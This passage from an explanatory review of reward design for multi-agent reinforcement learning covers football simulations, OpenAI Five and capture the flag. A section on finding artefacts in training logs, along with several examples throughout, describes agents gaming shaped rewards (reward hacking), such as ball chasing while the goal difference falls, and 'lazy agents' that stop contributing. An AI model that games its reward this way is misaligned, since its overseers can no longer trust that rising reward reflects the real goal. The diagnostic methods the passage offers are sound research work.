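The θs are weights. As written, the approach term grows with distance from the ball. A player 30 metres away receives three times as much reward for heading straight towards it as a player 10 metres away, so the incentive is strongest for the farthest players, who might do better to hold their positions.

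Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora compared three algorithms in this game. PPO teams kept one player in goal while the other two crowded together and chased the ball. With MAAC, which shares information between players only during training, the whole team chased the ball. With their own algorithm, TAAC, which also shares information during play, the team held a formation. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine whether a team clusters. MAAC learned slowly and never reached the later stages of training against other learned teams, so its chasing may be partly due to a lack of practice.

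Every team was trained with the approach term, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that term contributed. Clustering can have other causes. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained ten players at once in Google Research Football with no reward for approaching the ball, but still included a penalty for crowding together.

### Shooting too early

A reward for shooting can make a poor shot look better than a patient attack. Suppose the reward is 0.2 for a shot and 1 for a goal. A player can shoot now and score 5% of the time, or advance first. If it advances, it keeps the ball half the time and then scores with 20% of its shots.

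| Reward | Shoot now | Advance, then shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Goals and shots | 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20 |

*Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara, 2025) tries to correct this with data from 95 Japanese professional matches. It multiplies the shot reward by the share of real shots that came from the same part of the pitch. If that share is 2% for the long shot and 10% for the closer one, shooting now is worth 0.054 and advancing is worth 0.11, so advancing is better again.

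They also added a reward for realistic positioning, so that the trained players would resemble the real ones. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would produce a given behaviour, to estimate how much weight to give features such as a player's distance from the goal and from its team-mates.

In the test, four attackers played against eight defenders, starting from positions in real matches. The table compares the new method with DDQN (a standard Q-learning network) and a 2023 method by Fujii and colleagues that also learns from examples of real play. Distances are in simulator units, where half the length of the pitch is 1. The last two columns show how much each team's positions and actions differed from those of real players, with 0 meaning no difference.

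| Players | Average shooting distance | Difference in positions | Difference in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real players | 0.245 | – | – |
| Fujii and colleagues' method | 0.289 | 0.095 | 9.95 |
| DDQN | 0.255 | 0.158 | 0.406 |
| New method | 0.221 | 0.060 | 0.262 |

The player on the ball started 0.270 from goal on average. Fujii and colleagues' agents shot from further away than that, and Wakabayashi and colleagues report that these agents learned only to pass and shoot, without moving towards the goal. DDQN shot from only slightly further out than real players did, so its premature shooting was mild. The new method shot from closer in than the human average.

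Wakabayashi and colleagues suggest that fixed rewards for events such as shots and goals caused the unrealistic play, including the clustering they describe in earlier agents. They did not test this by removing those rewards. They also changed the shot and positioning rewards together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They measured how closely the agents resembled real players, which is a different measure from how many goals they scored.

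### Why more players make it worse

When several players can collect the same bonus, they may all pursue it even though this leaves the whole team worse off. Suppose one player has the ball and three team-mates can either hold their positions or run towards it. Each player who runs earns a bonus of 0.02 but leaves a gap, which reduces every team member's expected goal reward by 0.01.

A team-mate gains 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 by running, whatever the others do. But if all three run, each receives 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, compared with 0 if they all held their positions. The approach bonus has created a prisoner's dilemma among players who would otherwise agree about what to do. The bonus would have harmed the team much less if there had been only one potential runner.

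A player's bad habit can also deprive its team-mates of practice. If one player vibrates beside the ball, the others rarely receive a pass, so they learn little about how to use one. The first player then has even less reason to pass to them. This follows from how the players gather experience, but neither the TAAC nor the TiZero experiments measured it.

Lin and colleagues used one network for all ten players, with each player's number as an input. Training on one player's experience therefore improves the others, but it could also spread a bad habit from one player to the rest.

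### When one repair needs another

TAAC rewards players for approaching the ball and for staying apart. The balance between these two reward terms can determine where a player goes, regardless of whether it would be useful there.

Suppose two team-mates are at the ball and a third player, 20 metres away, can run to it at 0.1 metres per step. With an illustrative approach weight of 0.0001, the 200-step run earns about 0.2 in total. With a spacing weight of 0.00005 and a cap of 20 metres, the player earns 0.001 per step by staying put. Running to the ball reduces this spacing reward by a total of 0.1 before the player arrives, and by 0.001 on every later step.

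Running has therefore earned 0.1 more than staying by the time the player arrives. It remains the better choice only if the episode ends within 100 steps. With the spacing weight doubled, running breaks even with staying on arrival and falls behind afterwards. These rewards are the same whether or not the attack needed a third player.

The spacing term has another weakness because it averages an agent's distances to its team-mates. An attacker 2 metres from one team-mate and 40 metres from its goalkeeper earns the same reward as one 21 metres from both. A team can therefore earn a good spacing reward with two crowded attackers and a distant goalkeeper, which may partly explain why PPO teams played that way.

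TAAC also penalizes players during training for forming overly similar internal representations. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora did not test the reward terms separately, so it's unclear whether the formation came from the spacing reward, this penalty or the shared information.

Lin and colleagues added four terms to the goal reward: 0.0001 per step for holding the ball, 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal, −0.001 for crowding and −0.001 for leaving the pitch. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) starts from these terms, applies the crowding penalty to each pair of players, and then extends the reward further. The pairwise penalty gives more precise feedback because two crowded players now receive a smaller penalty than ten.

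Even a single robot's reward can need this kind of repair. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) switches off the reward for approaching the ball when the ball moves towards the goal after a successful dribble, because that reward would otherwise penalise the robot for sending the ball ahead of it.

### The task or the designer?

When a reward has many terms, the final behaviour may partly reflect the designer's idea of good football. TiZero's teams completed 19.2 passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the simulator's built-in team and 7.0 for TiKick, an earlier learned system. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence of teamwork, but they had also rewarded passing. TiZero's 85% win rate is better evidence that the team played well, though it doesn't show that the passing reward was necessary.

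Some designers shape style on purpose. In *Diversity is Strength* (2023), one learner receives an extra 0.0003 per step for holding the ball, to make its play more cautious. If a team held the ball throughout a 3,000-step match, this would add up to 0.9, almost as much as a goal. Another learner receives a bonus meant to improve its passing. Bansal and colleagues gave their penalty defender 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing upright, but only if the defence succeeded. They chose these rewards because the defending looked more realistic.

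Whether a strange habit is a fault depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is to imitate people, as it was for Wakabayashi and colleagues, unnatural positioning is a failure even when it wins matches, but it may be fine if the aim is to win. Andre and Teller noticed that their evolved players did not spread into positions as people would, and left open whether the flaw was in the evolved team or in human ideas about football.

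### Habits that come from the goal reward

Sparse reward can also produce narrow or odd-looking play. Andre and Teller's team evolved an offside trap while playing against the 1997 RoboCup champions. In an offside trap, defenders move up the pitch together so that attackers behind them can't legally receive a forward pass. By then, goals and wins dominated the team's score, and the small rewards for approaching and kicking the ball hardly mattered.

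The trap was also useful against opponents other than the one that had prompted it. At the 1998 contest, it helped the team draw with the much stronger side that won their group. Song and colleagues' goals-only teams relied on the scripted opponent's offside errors and were less versatile.

Bansal and colleagues saw similar overfitting even though their agents spent most of training on the sparse reward for winning. After very long training, some agents played well against their usual opponent but badly against agents from another training run. In humanoid sumo, agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their test bouts on average, while those that also met versions from the most recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole training history, which raised their win rate from 34% to 50%.

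Training several policies together also helped the humanoids, but made little difference to the four-legged wrestlers. Bansal and colleagues suspect those wrestlers behaved too similarly from one run to the next. Neither fix required changing the reward.

### Habits that fade

The best defence of dense reward is that it can teach basic skills and then disappear. Bansal and colleagues did this by gradually shifting the weight from dense reward to the result:

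rₜ = αₜ × dense reward + (1 − αₜ) × result, which arrives only on the last step

The weight α on the dense reward falls steadily from 1 to 0. When α is 0.9, a humanoid earns 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for standing for 200 steps and only 100 for winning. When α has fallen to 0.1, it earns 100 for standing and 900 for winning. In a typical run, the dense reward lasted for only 10–15% of training.

Agents trained this way clearly beat those that kept the dense reward, in both sumo and penalty kicks, and needed less experience. Yet Bansal and colleagues found the dense reward crucial early on, because without it the agents could not discover how to win. The harm in this experiment came from keeping the dense reward too long.

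Stronger opponents can also stop a bad habit from working. A kicker that carried the ball could score against a defender that only stood upright, but a defender from the other training scheme stopped it easily. In Liu and colleagues' two-against-two football, ball chasing likewise rose and then fell during training. Fading out the dense reward is less certain to remove bad habits in larger teams, where players may already have adapted to one another's habits by the time the reward is gone.

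### Finding an artefact in the training logs

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward and doing poorly on the true reward as a result. It calls a substitute unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A designer can look for violations by recording each reward term separately, along with the result of each match. The numbers in this example are illustrative averages per match.

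| Training updates | Approach reward | Ball-progress reward | Goal difference | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Between updates 200 and 300, the goal difference halved while the approach reward doubled. The total rises throughout, so a designer who logged only the total would think the team was still improving. Logging the approach reward separately for each player would show whether one player or the whole team was collecting it.

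Other measures of teamwork can mislead too. MAAC's teams had the most changes of possession between team-mates, but video showed the players crowded together, so possession probably changed by accident rather than through passing. On a real robot, the goal count also needs checking. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* counted physical goals separately from the training reward because the robot's estimate of the ball's position sometimes registered a goal that hadn't happened.

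A suspicious log doesn't prove that a reward term caused the problem, since the opponents may have improved. To check, the designer can save the team, keep training one copy with the suspect term and another without it, and test both against opponents that neither has faced. If the copy without the term drops the habit and wins more often, the term was probably harmful. If it wins less often, the habit may have been useful.

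## Should reward go to the player who acted or to the whole team?

A team reward matches the designer's real aim, since a football team wins or loses together. But it gives each player little information about its own part in the result. An individual reward gives much clearer feedback but can encourage a player to act against the team.

Suppose a player has the ball and scores with 10% of its shots. It can also pass to an unmarked team-mate who scores with 40%.

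| Who receives +1 for a goal | Shoot | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both players | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If only the scorer receives the reward, a player learns never to pass. If the player is rewarded when a team-mate scores too, passing is worth four times as much as shooting, but the player has to learn this from a reward that also depends on what its team-mates do.

### How team-mates add noise

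A simpler game shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n players makes one decision per match and chooses a good or a bad action with equal probability. Each good action adds 1 to the team reward and each bad one adds 0. A player's own choice always changes the reward by 1, but its team-mates' choices also vary at random, with a standard deviation of

noise = √((n − 1) / 4)

This is 0.5 in a team of 2 and 1.58 in a team of 11. To find out which action is better, the player compares its average reward after each one. Over m matches, split evenly between the two actions, the standard error of that comparison is 2 × noise / √m. Getting it down to 0.25, a quarter of the true difference, takes

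m = 64 × noise²

or 16 matches in a team of 2 and 160 in a team of 11. With an individual reward, one match with each action would be enough.

All eleven players can learn from the same 160 matches, so the number of matches needed grows only in proportion to the number of team-mates. Real football is harder, because each player makes hundreds of decisions whose effects don't simply add up.

### How much experience a larger team needs

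Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any algorithm that sees only the team reward will, in some tasks, need a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In their worst case, each of n agents has one right action, which earns 1, and one wrong action, which earns 0. The learner sees only the average.

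That average can take only n + 1 different values. After m trials the learner has therefore seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible sequences of rewards, and it can't have more final policies than that to choose from. But there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right actions. With too few trials, the learner can't have a good policy for most of them. To come within 0.05 of the best average, it needs at least

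m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. For 1,000 agents this is about 46, and for 100,000 it is about 2,780. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, and suggest that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days. The formula itself guarantees only about 2,780 days, which is still more than seven years. For 11 agents it gives less than one trial, so the theorem doesn't tell us anything useful about a single football team.

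If the learner observes each agent's own reward, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. The chance of a badly wrong estimate for any one agent falls exponentially with the number of trials, so getting every agent's estimate right takes only a few more trials than getting one right. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about as many trials as going from 10 to 100. This assumes that only a limited number of neighbours directly affect each agent, that these neighbours are known, and that the learner explores every local situation often enough.

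The theorem also assumes that the learner uses the separate rewards to work out what each action does, then chooses the policy with the highest total reward. So it supports recording each player's reward separately, but not having each player maximise its own.

Bagnell and Ng compared team and local rewards in an experiment with a ring of computers, where a machine is more likely to crash if its neighbour has crashed. The agents had to decide when to reboot. When they learned from the total reward, the number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines, but it stayed about the same, even with more than 100 machines, when each agent learned only from rewards in its own neighbourhood. Bagnell and Ng warn, however, that learning from local rewards may not lead to the best policy for the whole network.

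### The lazy agent

A team reward can also lead one player to stop learning. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. It arises when one agent learns a useful policy before the other. When the second agent explores, it gets in the first one's way and lowers the team reward, so it learns to do very little. Researchers have since reported lazy agents in teams of language models.

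In the passing example, the weaker player lowers the team's chance of a goal from 40% to 10% whenever it shoots. Under a team reward, it learns to pass every time, which is the right choice at its current level. But it then stops practising its shooting, even if practice would have made it as good as its team-mate. Under an individual reward, it would keep shooting, so the team would score fewer goals now but might benefit later.

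In *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht (2016) observed that a single controller running two attackers used only one of them in Half Field Offense, a simulated football task built on RoboCup software. Leaving the other attacker idle may have hurt the team very little, because one attacker can score alone when there are no opponents.

Hausknecht then gave the attackers separate controllers and linked them either by sharing some network layers or by having them learn from a common store of experience. Both methods encouraged both attackers to take part, and the common store left the smallest gap in performance between them. This makes sense because a weaker player can then learn from its team-mate's successful shots without missing as many itself.

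Against one opponent, both versions scored reasonably often, but taking part didn't lead to teamwork. The attackers relied on individual attacks and never learned to pass.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

In OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues used the team spirit setting, written τ, to blend each hero's own reward with the team's average:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the raw reward of hero i, ρ̄ is the average raw reward of the five heroes, and rᵢ is hero i's final reward. With τ = 0 each hero receives only its own raw reward, and with τ = 1 all five receive the same reward.

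Suppose a hero can either collect gold worth 1 to itself or protect its four team-mates, who then earn 0.5 each. Protecting them is worth 2 to the team, twice as much as the gold. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives

- 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 for collecting the gold;
- 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for protecting its team-mates.

The table repeats this for other values of τ. The last column compares the random variation from the team-mates' rewards with the weight on the hero's own reward, assuming that all five raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount.

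| Team spirit τ | Collect gold | Protect team-mates | Relative noise from team-mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

Protecting the team becomes the better choice only when τ is above 0.83. At that level, the noise from team-mates is about as large as the hero's own signal.

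Berner and colleagues therefore started with a low τ, to give each hero clear feedback while it learned to fight, and raised it later to optimise the whole team's success. In the original ten-month run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. In a second run from scratch, called Rerun, they began raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days, when the team's TrueSkill rating was about 210. They had planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun matched the original's skill first.

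Reaching that level therefore did not require a fully shared reward. One likely reason is that many of the largest rewards, such as those for winning and destroying buildings, went to every hero regardless of τ.

The appendix also reports a smaller experiment that compared fixed values of τ. Below a rating of 125, the team with τ = 0 learned fastest. At ratings of 150 and 175, the team with τ = 0.5 learned fastest. The version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, so the experiment covers only the early part of training. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 would be best later on. They didn't have the resources to repeat every run, so small differences between nearby values are unreliable.

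The timing of other changes may also matter. In Rerun, the team's rating fell when heroes started using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that either side can pick up after its owner dies. In the original run, the designers added this item only after τ had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards more variable and so harder to predict, but they didn't test whether a higher τ would have prevented the problem.

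A designer can also reward an agent directly for its partner's progress. In *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, Wang, Das and Millard (2023) trained a simulated four-legged wrestler to join a partner against a slightly stronger opponent. The newcomer earned reward when it or its partner moved towards the opponent, and when the opponent backed away. It also received 500 for a team win and −400 for a loss. The team lost more often than it won at first, but this had reversed by the end of training. Wang and colleagues didn't train a newcomer without the partner reward, so we can't tell whether it helped.

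### Difference rewards

Team spirit gives an equal share of the pooled reward to everyone, including players who contributed nothing. A difference reward instead compares the team's result with what it would have been without the player:

Dᵢ = G(all players) − G(all players except i)

where G is the team reward. For example, suppose three defenders face three attackers, and the team earns 1 for each attacker that someone is marking. Defenders A and B both mark the first attacker, C marks the second, and nobody marks the third.

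| Defender | Team reward | Individual reward for marking someone | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

If A moves to the third attacker, the team reward rises to 3. Without A it would be 2, so A's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. A's individual reward stays at 1, so it gives A no reason to move.

A player can't raise its difference reward by harming the team. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the player's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The difference reward can also remove the noise. In the earlier game of good and bad actions, it equals the player's own contribution, so a player in a team of 11 would need one match with each action instead of 160.

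Sunehag and colleagues trace difference rewards to 2004 work by Tumer and Wolpert. They note that agents learn easily from these rewards, but that calculating them requires knowledge about the state of the whole system, which can make them impractical.

The difference reward is easy to calculate in the marking example because the reward is a simple count at one moment. In a full match, the other players and the opponents would have behaved differently without A, so the designer would have to return a simulator to the same position, replay the match without A, and average many replays to allow for chance. Robots on a real pitch can't replay a match like this. The designer also can't calculate a difference reward exactly from the final result alone, without a model of how the players' actions produced it.

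Difference rewards also don't solve the problem of finding the first success. In the rover task that needs three rovers at a target, a rover waiting there alone gets a difference reward of zero, because the team earns nothing with or without it. Once all three arrive, each receives the full reward, because the team would lose it if any one of them were missing.

### Learning to divide the credit

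Sunehag and colleagues proposed learning the division from experience instead. Their method is VDN, which Gu and colleagues later used to train their four defenders. It approximates the team's expected return as a sum:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Each term depends only on one agent's action aᵢ and that agent's history hᵢ of observations and actions. Training adjusts the terms together so that their sum predicts the team's return. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the resulting credit as depending on how well an agent's situation and action predict that return.

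Suppose a team gets a reward of 3 if only A acts, 1 if only B acts, 4 if both act and 0 if neither does. The method can fit this exactly by giving A's action a value of 3 and B's a value of 1. But it can't fit the earlier left-or-right game, which gives a reward of 10 when the players' choices match and 0 otherwise. If the players try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum is 5 for every combination, so neither player learns which side to choose.

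The individual terms are also hard to interpret. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no single term estimates an expected return. Adding 2 to every value for player A and subtracting 2 from every value for player B leaves the sum unchanged, so the terms can rank a player's own actions but can't show which player is more valuable.

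Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on two-player maze tasks in which each agent saw only a small area around itself. It did much better than a central controller or two independent learners that both received the team reward. It did better still when combined with other techniques, such as a network shared by the agents. Sharing a network helps prevent lazy agents because both players learn the same skills, but it can also stop them from taking different roles. In some versions, Sunehag and colleagues therefore gave each agent a role label as an extra input.

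### When dividing roles pays

A lazy player and a specialist can look the same. A defender who stays back while a team-mate attacks may be idle or may be preventing a counter-attack. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies which team rewards make it worthwhile for players to specialise.

In the basic model, each player divides one unit of effort among several tasks. The reward function combines the players' efforts on each task into a task score, then combines the task scores into one team reward. Each step can use the minimum, mean or maximum.

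Suppose two players have to follow the ball and block an opponent. If the score for each task is the larger of the two efforts, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores, then

- specialists, who each put all their effort into a different task, score 1 on both tasks and earn 1;
- identical players do best by splitting their effort equally, which scores 0.5 on both tasks and earns 0.5.

Specialising therefore gains 0.5. If each task score were instead the smaller effort, the specialists would score 0 on both tasks, while the identical players would still earn 0.5. The table shows how much more the best team earns when its players may differ than when they must be identical.

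| How the task scores combine | Task score is the minimum effort | Mean effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom right cell is zero because both players can concentrate on the same task. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that specialising can help when spreading the same total effort more unevenly among the players raises a task's score, and that it never helps when doing so can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. This rule assumes that players can split their effort between tasks. If each has to choose a single task, combining mean effort with the minimum score also gives a gain of 0.5, because identical players would leave one task undone.

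Amir and colleagues then tested the idea in a football drill. Two learning players started in midfield with the ball ahead of them and a scripted defender behind them, chasing the ball. The team reward rose as the ball moved towards the goal and as the defender fell further behind the ball. They added a second part to the reward for closeness to the ball and to the defender, combined in one of four ways. The gain from separate networks is the return of players with separate networks minus that of players sharing one network, averaged over six training runs.

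| How the two task scores combine | How the players' efforts combine | Gain from separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Mean | Maximum | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
| Minimum | Minimum | −0.08 ± 0.73 |

The theory correctly predicted which rewards would favour separate networks, even though it covered only part of the total reward. With minimum and maximum, the players with separate networks split up, one going to the ball and the other to the opponent, while players with a shared network both went to the same target. The two results near zero suggest that the drill didn't favour separate networks by default.

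These gains are measured in reward, which includes the added part, so they don't show that the specialised teams would have scored more goals. Amir and colleagues also say the result needs testing in other settings, since this was a single drill.

Players can take different roles without separate networks. Amir and colleagues used a navigation task where each player should go to a different target, and gave players that shared a network a sensor to detect each other. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank, because the players sharing a network could see where their team-mates were and choose different targets.

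## How can cooperation emerge from rewards that never mention it?

Some teams have learned to pass without any reward for passing, spreading out or helping a team-mate. The best-documented case is Liu and colleagues' two-against-two football game, in which players earned reward for scoring, running towards the ball and sending it towards the opponents' goal, and lost reward for conceding. None of these rewards or penalties depended on the position of a player's team-mate.

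### Rewards that evolve with results

The four players in each match were picked at random from the population of 32, so a player had a new team-mate in almost every match and little to gain from habits that suited only one partner. The pitch was between 20 and 28 metres long, and the players and the ball started in random places. Players could run through one another, so they could not foul or block.

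In the most elaborate version, each kind of reward j had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, and a player learned to maximise

E[Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ,ₜ]

These weights and discount factors differed between players and evolved during training. Every player had an Elo rating R, a number borrowed from chess that predicts win rates from past results:

expected win rate of i against j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

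A player could copy a rival once its win rate against that rival fell to 47%, which means trailing by about 21 Elo points. It copied the rival's network and had a 50% chance of taking each of the rival's settings. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by about 20%. A player had to learn from 2 billion steps of experience before its first copy, and then wait at least 400 million steps between copies.

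Only match results affect the rating. A player with a large weight on running at the ball may collect a lot of reward, but if it keeps losing, it will soon copy a rival whose weights may be different. Mutations were rare, so much of the early change probably came from selection among the players' different starting weights.

The reward for running at the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others. Its discount factor also fell, while those for the ball's speed towards goal and for the goal rewards rose. The weights on scoring and conceding evolved separately. A lower discount factor weakens a reward further. In the earlier example, a player running at the ball earned 0.002 per step. Doing this indefinitely would give a discounted total of 0.002 / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 with γ = 0.99 but only 0.02 with γ = 0.9. With a lower discount factor, a player therefore gives up less of this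 reward by holding its position and waiting for a pass.

### From ball chasing to passing

The players' behaviour changed in the same order as their rewards. They moved randomly at first, then learned to run at the ball. Their average speed towards it rose quickly, and team-mates crowded around it. Later this speed fell, and team-mates spent more of each match at least 5 metres apart.

The passing figures are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues counted a pass when two team-mates kicked the ball consecutively, and an interception when an opponent kicked it next. The overall rates of both stayed flat throughout training. But passes of more than 10 metres on a 24-metre test pitch rose sharply until they were as common as interceptions over the same distance.

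Harder kicking alone wouldn't explain the rise in long passes, because it should also have produced more long interceptions, which stayed flat. If a long kick were equally likely to reach each of the other three players, interceptions would be twice as common as passes. The rise therefore suggests that players were either aiming at team-mates or moving to where the ball would go.

Liu and colleagues then tested the players in a situation where passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and a team-mate waited on the left or the right. The table compares the same player at two points in training. Each pair of numbers gives the totals over 100 five-second attempts, with the team-mate on one side and then on the other.

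| Training steps | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

At 5 billion steps, the player always tried to dribble, wherever its team-mate stood. The 31 passes on one side were therefore probably accidental, so simply counting passes can be misleading. By 80 billion steps, the player looked for a pass and chose its direction according to its team-mate's position. In one case the team-mate passed the ball straight back. This is good evidence that this player learned to pass, but we can't tell from it how many of the other 31 players did.

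Another test, called counterfactual policy divergence, measures how much a player's decisions depend on each thing it sees. At each step, the researchers replaced one part of the observation, such as the team-mate's position, with ten alternatives and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. The ball's position had a strong influence that peaked early. The influence of the other players levelled off, then grew after about 5 billion steps as players stopped running straight at the ball. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the team-mate's position became increasingly influential, and it had more influence than either opponent's position.

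### Why a player would start to pass

The dense rewards first teach the players to reach the ball and move it forward. Selection by match results then shrinks the reward for running at the ball, because players who still chase it lose to players who don't. This removes a reason to crowd the ball, but players also need a reason to pass it.

That reason probably comes from better opponents. A player with the ball can dribble alone, or it can pass and let its team-mate shoot. Passing is worth

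(chance that the pass arrives) × (chance that the receiver scores)

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage of training | Dribbler scores | Pass arrives | Receiver scores | Value of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents can't tackle | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Opponents have learned to tackle | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Team-mates have learned to expect passes | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

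Passing is equally valuable in the first two rows, but it becomes the better choice in the second because dribbling is less valuable against better opponents. Self-play supplies these opponents automatically. Once players pass more often, their team-mates get practice at receiving, which makes passing more valuable still.

The experiments support some parts of this explanation better than others. Liu and colleagues added one component at a time and measured goal difference against three fixed teams. They chose teams with no clear best among them: the first avoided defeat against the second in 59.7% of matches, the second against the third in 71.1%, and the third against the first in 65.3%. Players improved quickly once evolution began at 2 billion steps. Dense rewards made early learning much easier. With separate discount factors, the team reached a goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion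 steps instead of 35 billion, but it ended up weaker than the team trained without them.

These ablations, experiments that add or remove one component, show what made the teams stronger but not what made them pass. No variant combined the dense rewards with fixed weights, so the evidence that shrinking the running reward ended the ball chasing is that the two happened at about the same time. The researchers didn't vary the opponents' strength on its own, so the explanation of why passing became advantageous is an interpretation too.

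### Capture the flag

Evolving rewards had already worked in a different game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the opponents' flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player tagged by an opponent is sent back to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screen and played each game on a new random map.

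The game's scoreboard awards points for events such as picking up or capturing a flag. Each agent had its own reward for each of 13 point values. As in the football experiment, the agents learned from these dense rewards, while evolution kept and adjusted the rewards based only on which agents won. Unlike in the football experiment, the system matched agents of similar skill, so that the result of each match was uncertain enough to be informative.

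Although a Dota 2 team rewarded only for winning learned slowly but well, the self-play agents here learned nothing from that reward alone. With the game's standard points as a fixed reward, they improved but levelled off below strong human players. The full system performed well above those players.

The full system also had a memory that worked at two speeds, and it used a population instead of self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues tested a population with the standard points, and the full system without the two-speed memory. Comparing those two comes closest to isolating the benefit of evolving the rewards. But the researchers again measured playing strength, so the comparison can't show whether evolved rewards produced more teamwork.

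The evidence on teamwork is descriptive. The researchers cut the matches into two-second pieces and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 types of behaviour. The agents' reward weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. Following a team-mate became very common midway through the 450,000 training games and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common towards the end.

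The strongest agents had largely stopped following their team-mates, even though following looks like cooperation. It may be better teamwork for one agent to stay at the base while the other attacks, although the two rarely meet. A researcher who measured cooperation by how often team-mates stay together would have concluded that it declined as the teams improved.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested the agents with team-mates they had never met, including human players drawn from a group of 40. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. A human beat a pair of agents only when playing alongside an agent, and even then had a 5% chance of winning. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with strangers.

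This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A strong agent can help a human win just by playing well on its own. The agents' aim was also better, with 80% of their tags hitting compared with 48% for humans, although they kept a higher win rate when the researchers reduced their accuracy to about the human level. And the ratings assume that a team's strength is the sum of its members' skills:

chance that blue wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(blue total − red total) / 400))

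The formula has no term for how well two players work together, so one could detect teamwork by looking for pairs that win more often than it predicts.

After six hours of practice on a single map, two professional games testers could consistently beat the agents through teamwork. They had learned the agents' preferred routes and talked to each other to coordinate avoiding them. On random maps, where they lacked this advantage, they won only 25% of games.

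### Humanoids that practised before they played

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, replaced the simple sphere-shaped players with human-like bodies that have 56 controllable joint movements. Learning to pass is much harder when a player first has to learn to stand. They therefore split the training into three stages:

- **Imitation.** The players learned to move by copying about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion recorded from human footballers.
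- **Drills.** They practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point.
- **Matches.** They played two-against-two football, with a penalty for moving in ways too unlike the skills from the drills.

In the matches, the players earned rewards for goals and, again, dense rewards for approaching the ball and moving it towards goal. The two players on a team were copies of each other, unlike the random partners in the earlier experiment. Training lasted 80 billion steps, or about six weeks.

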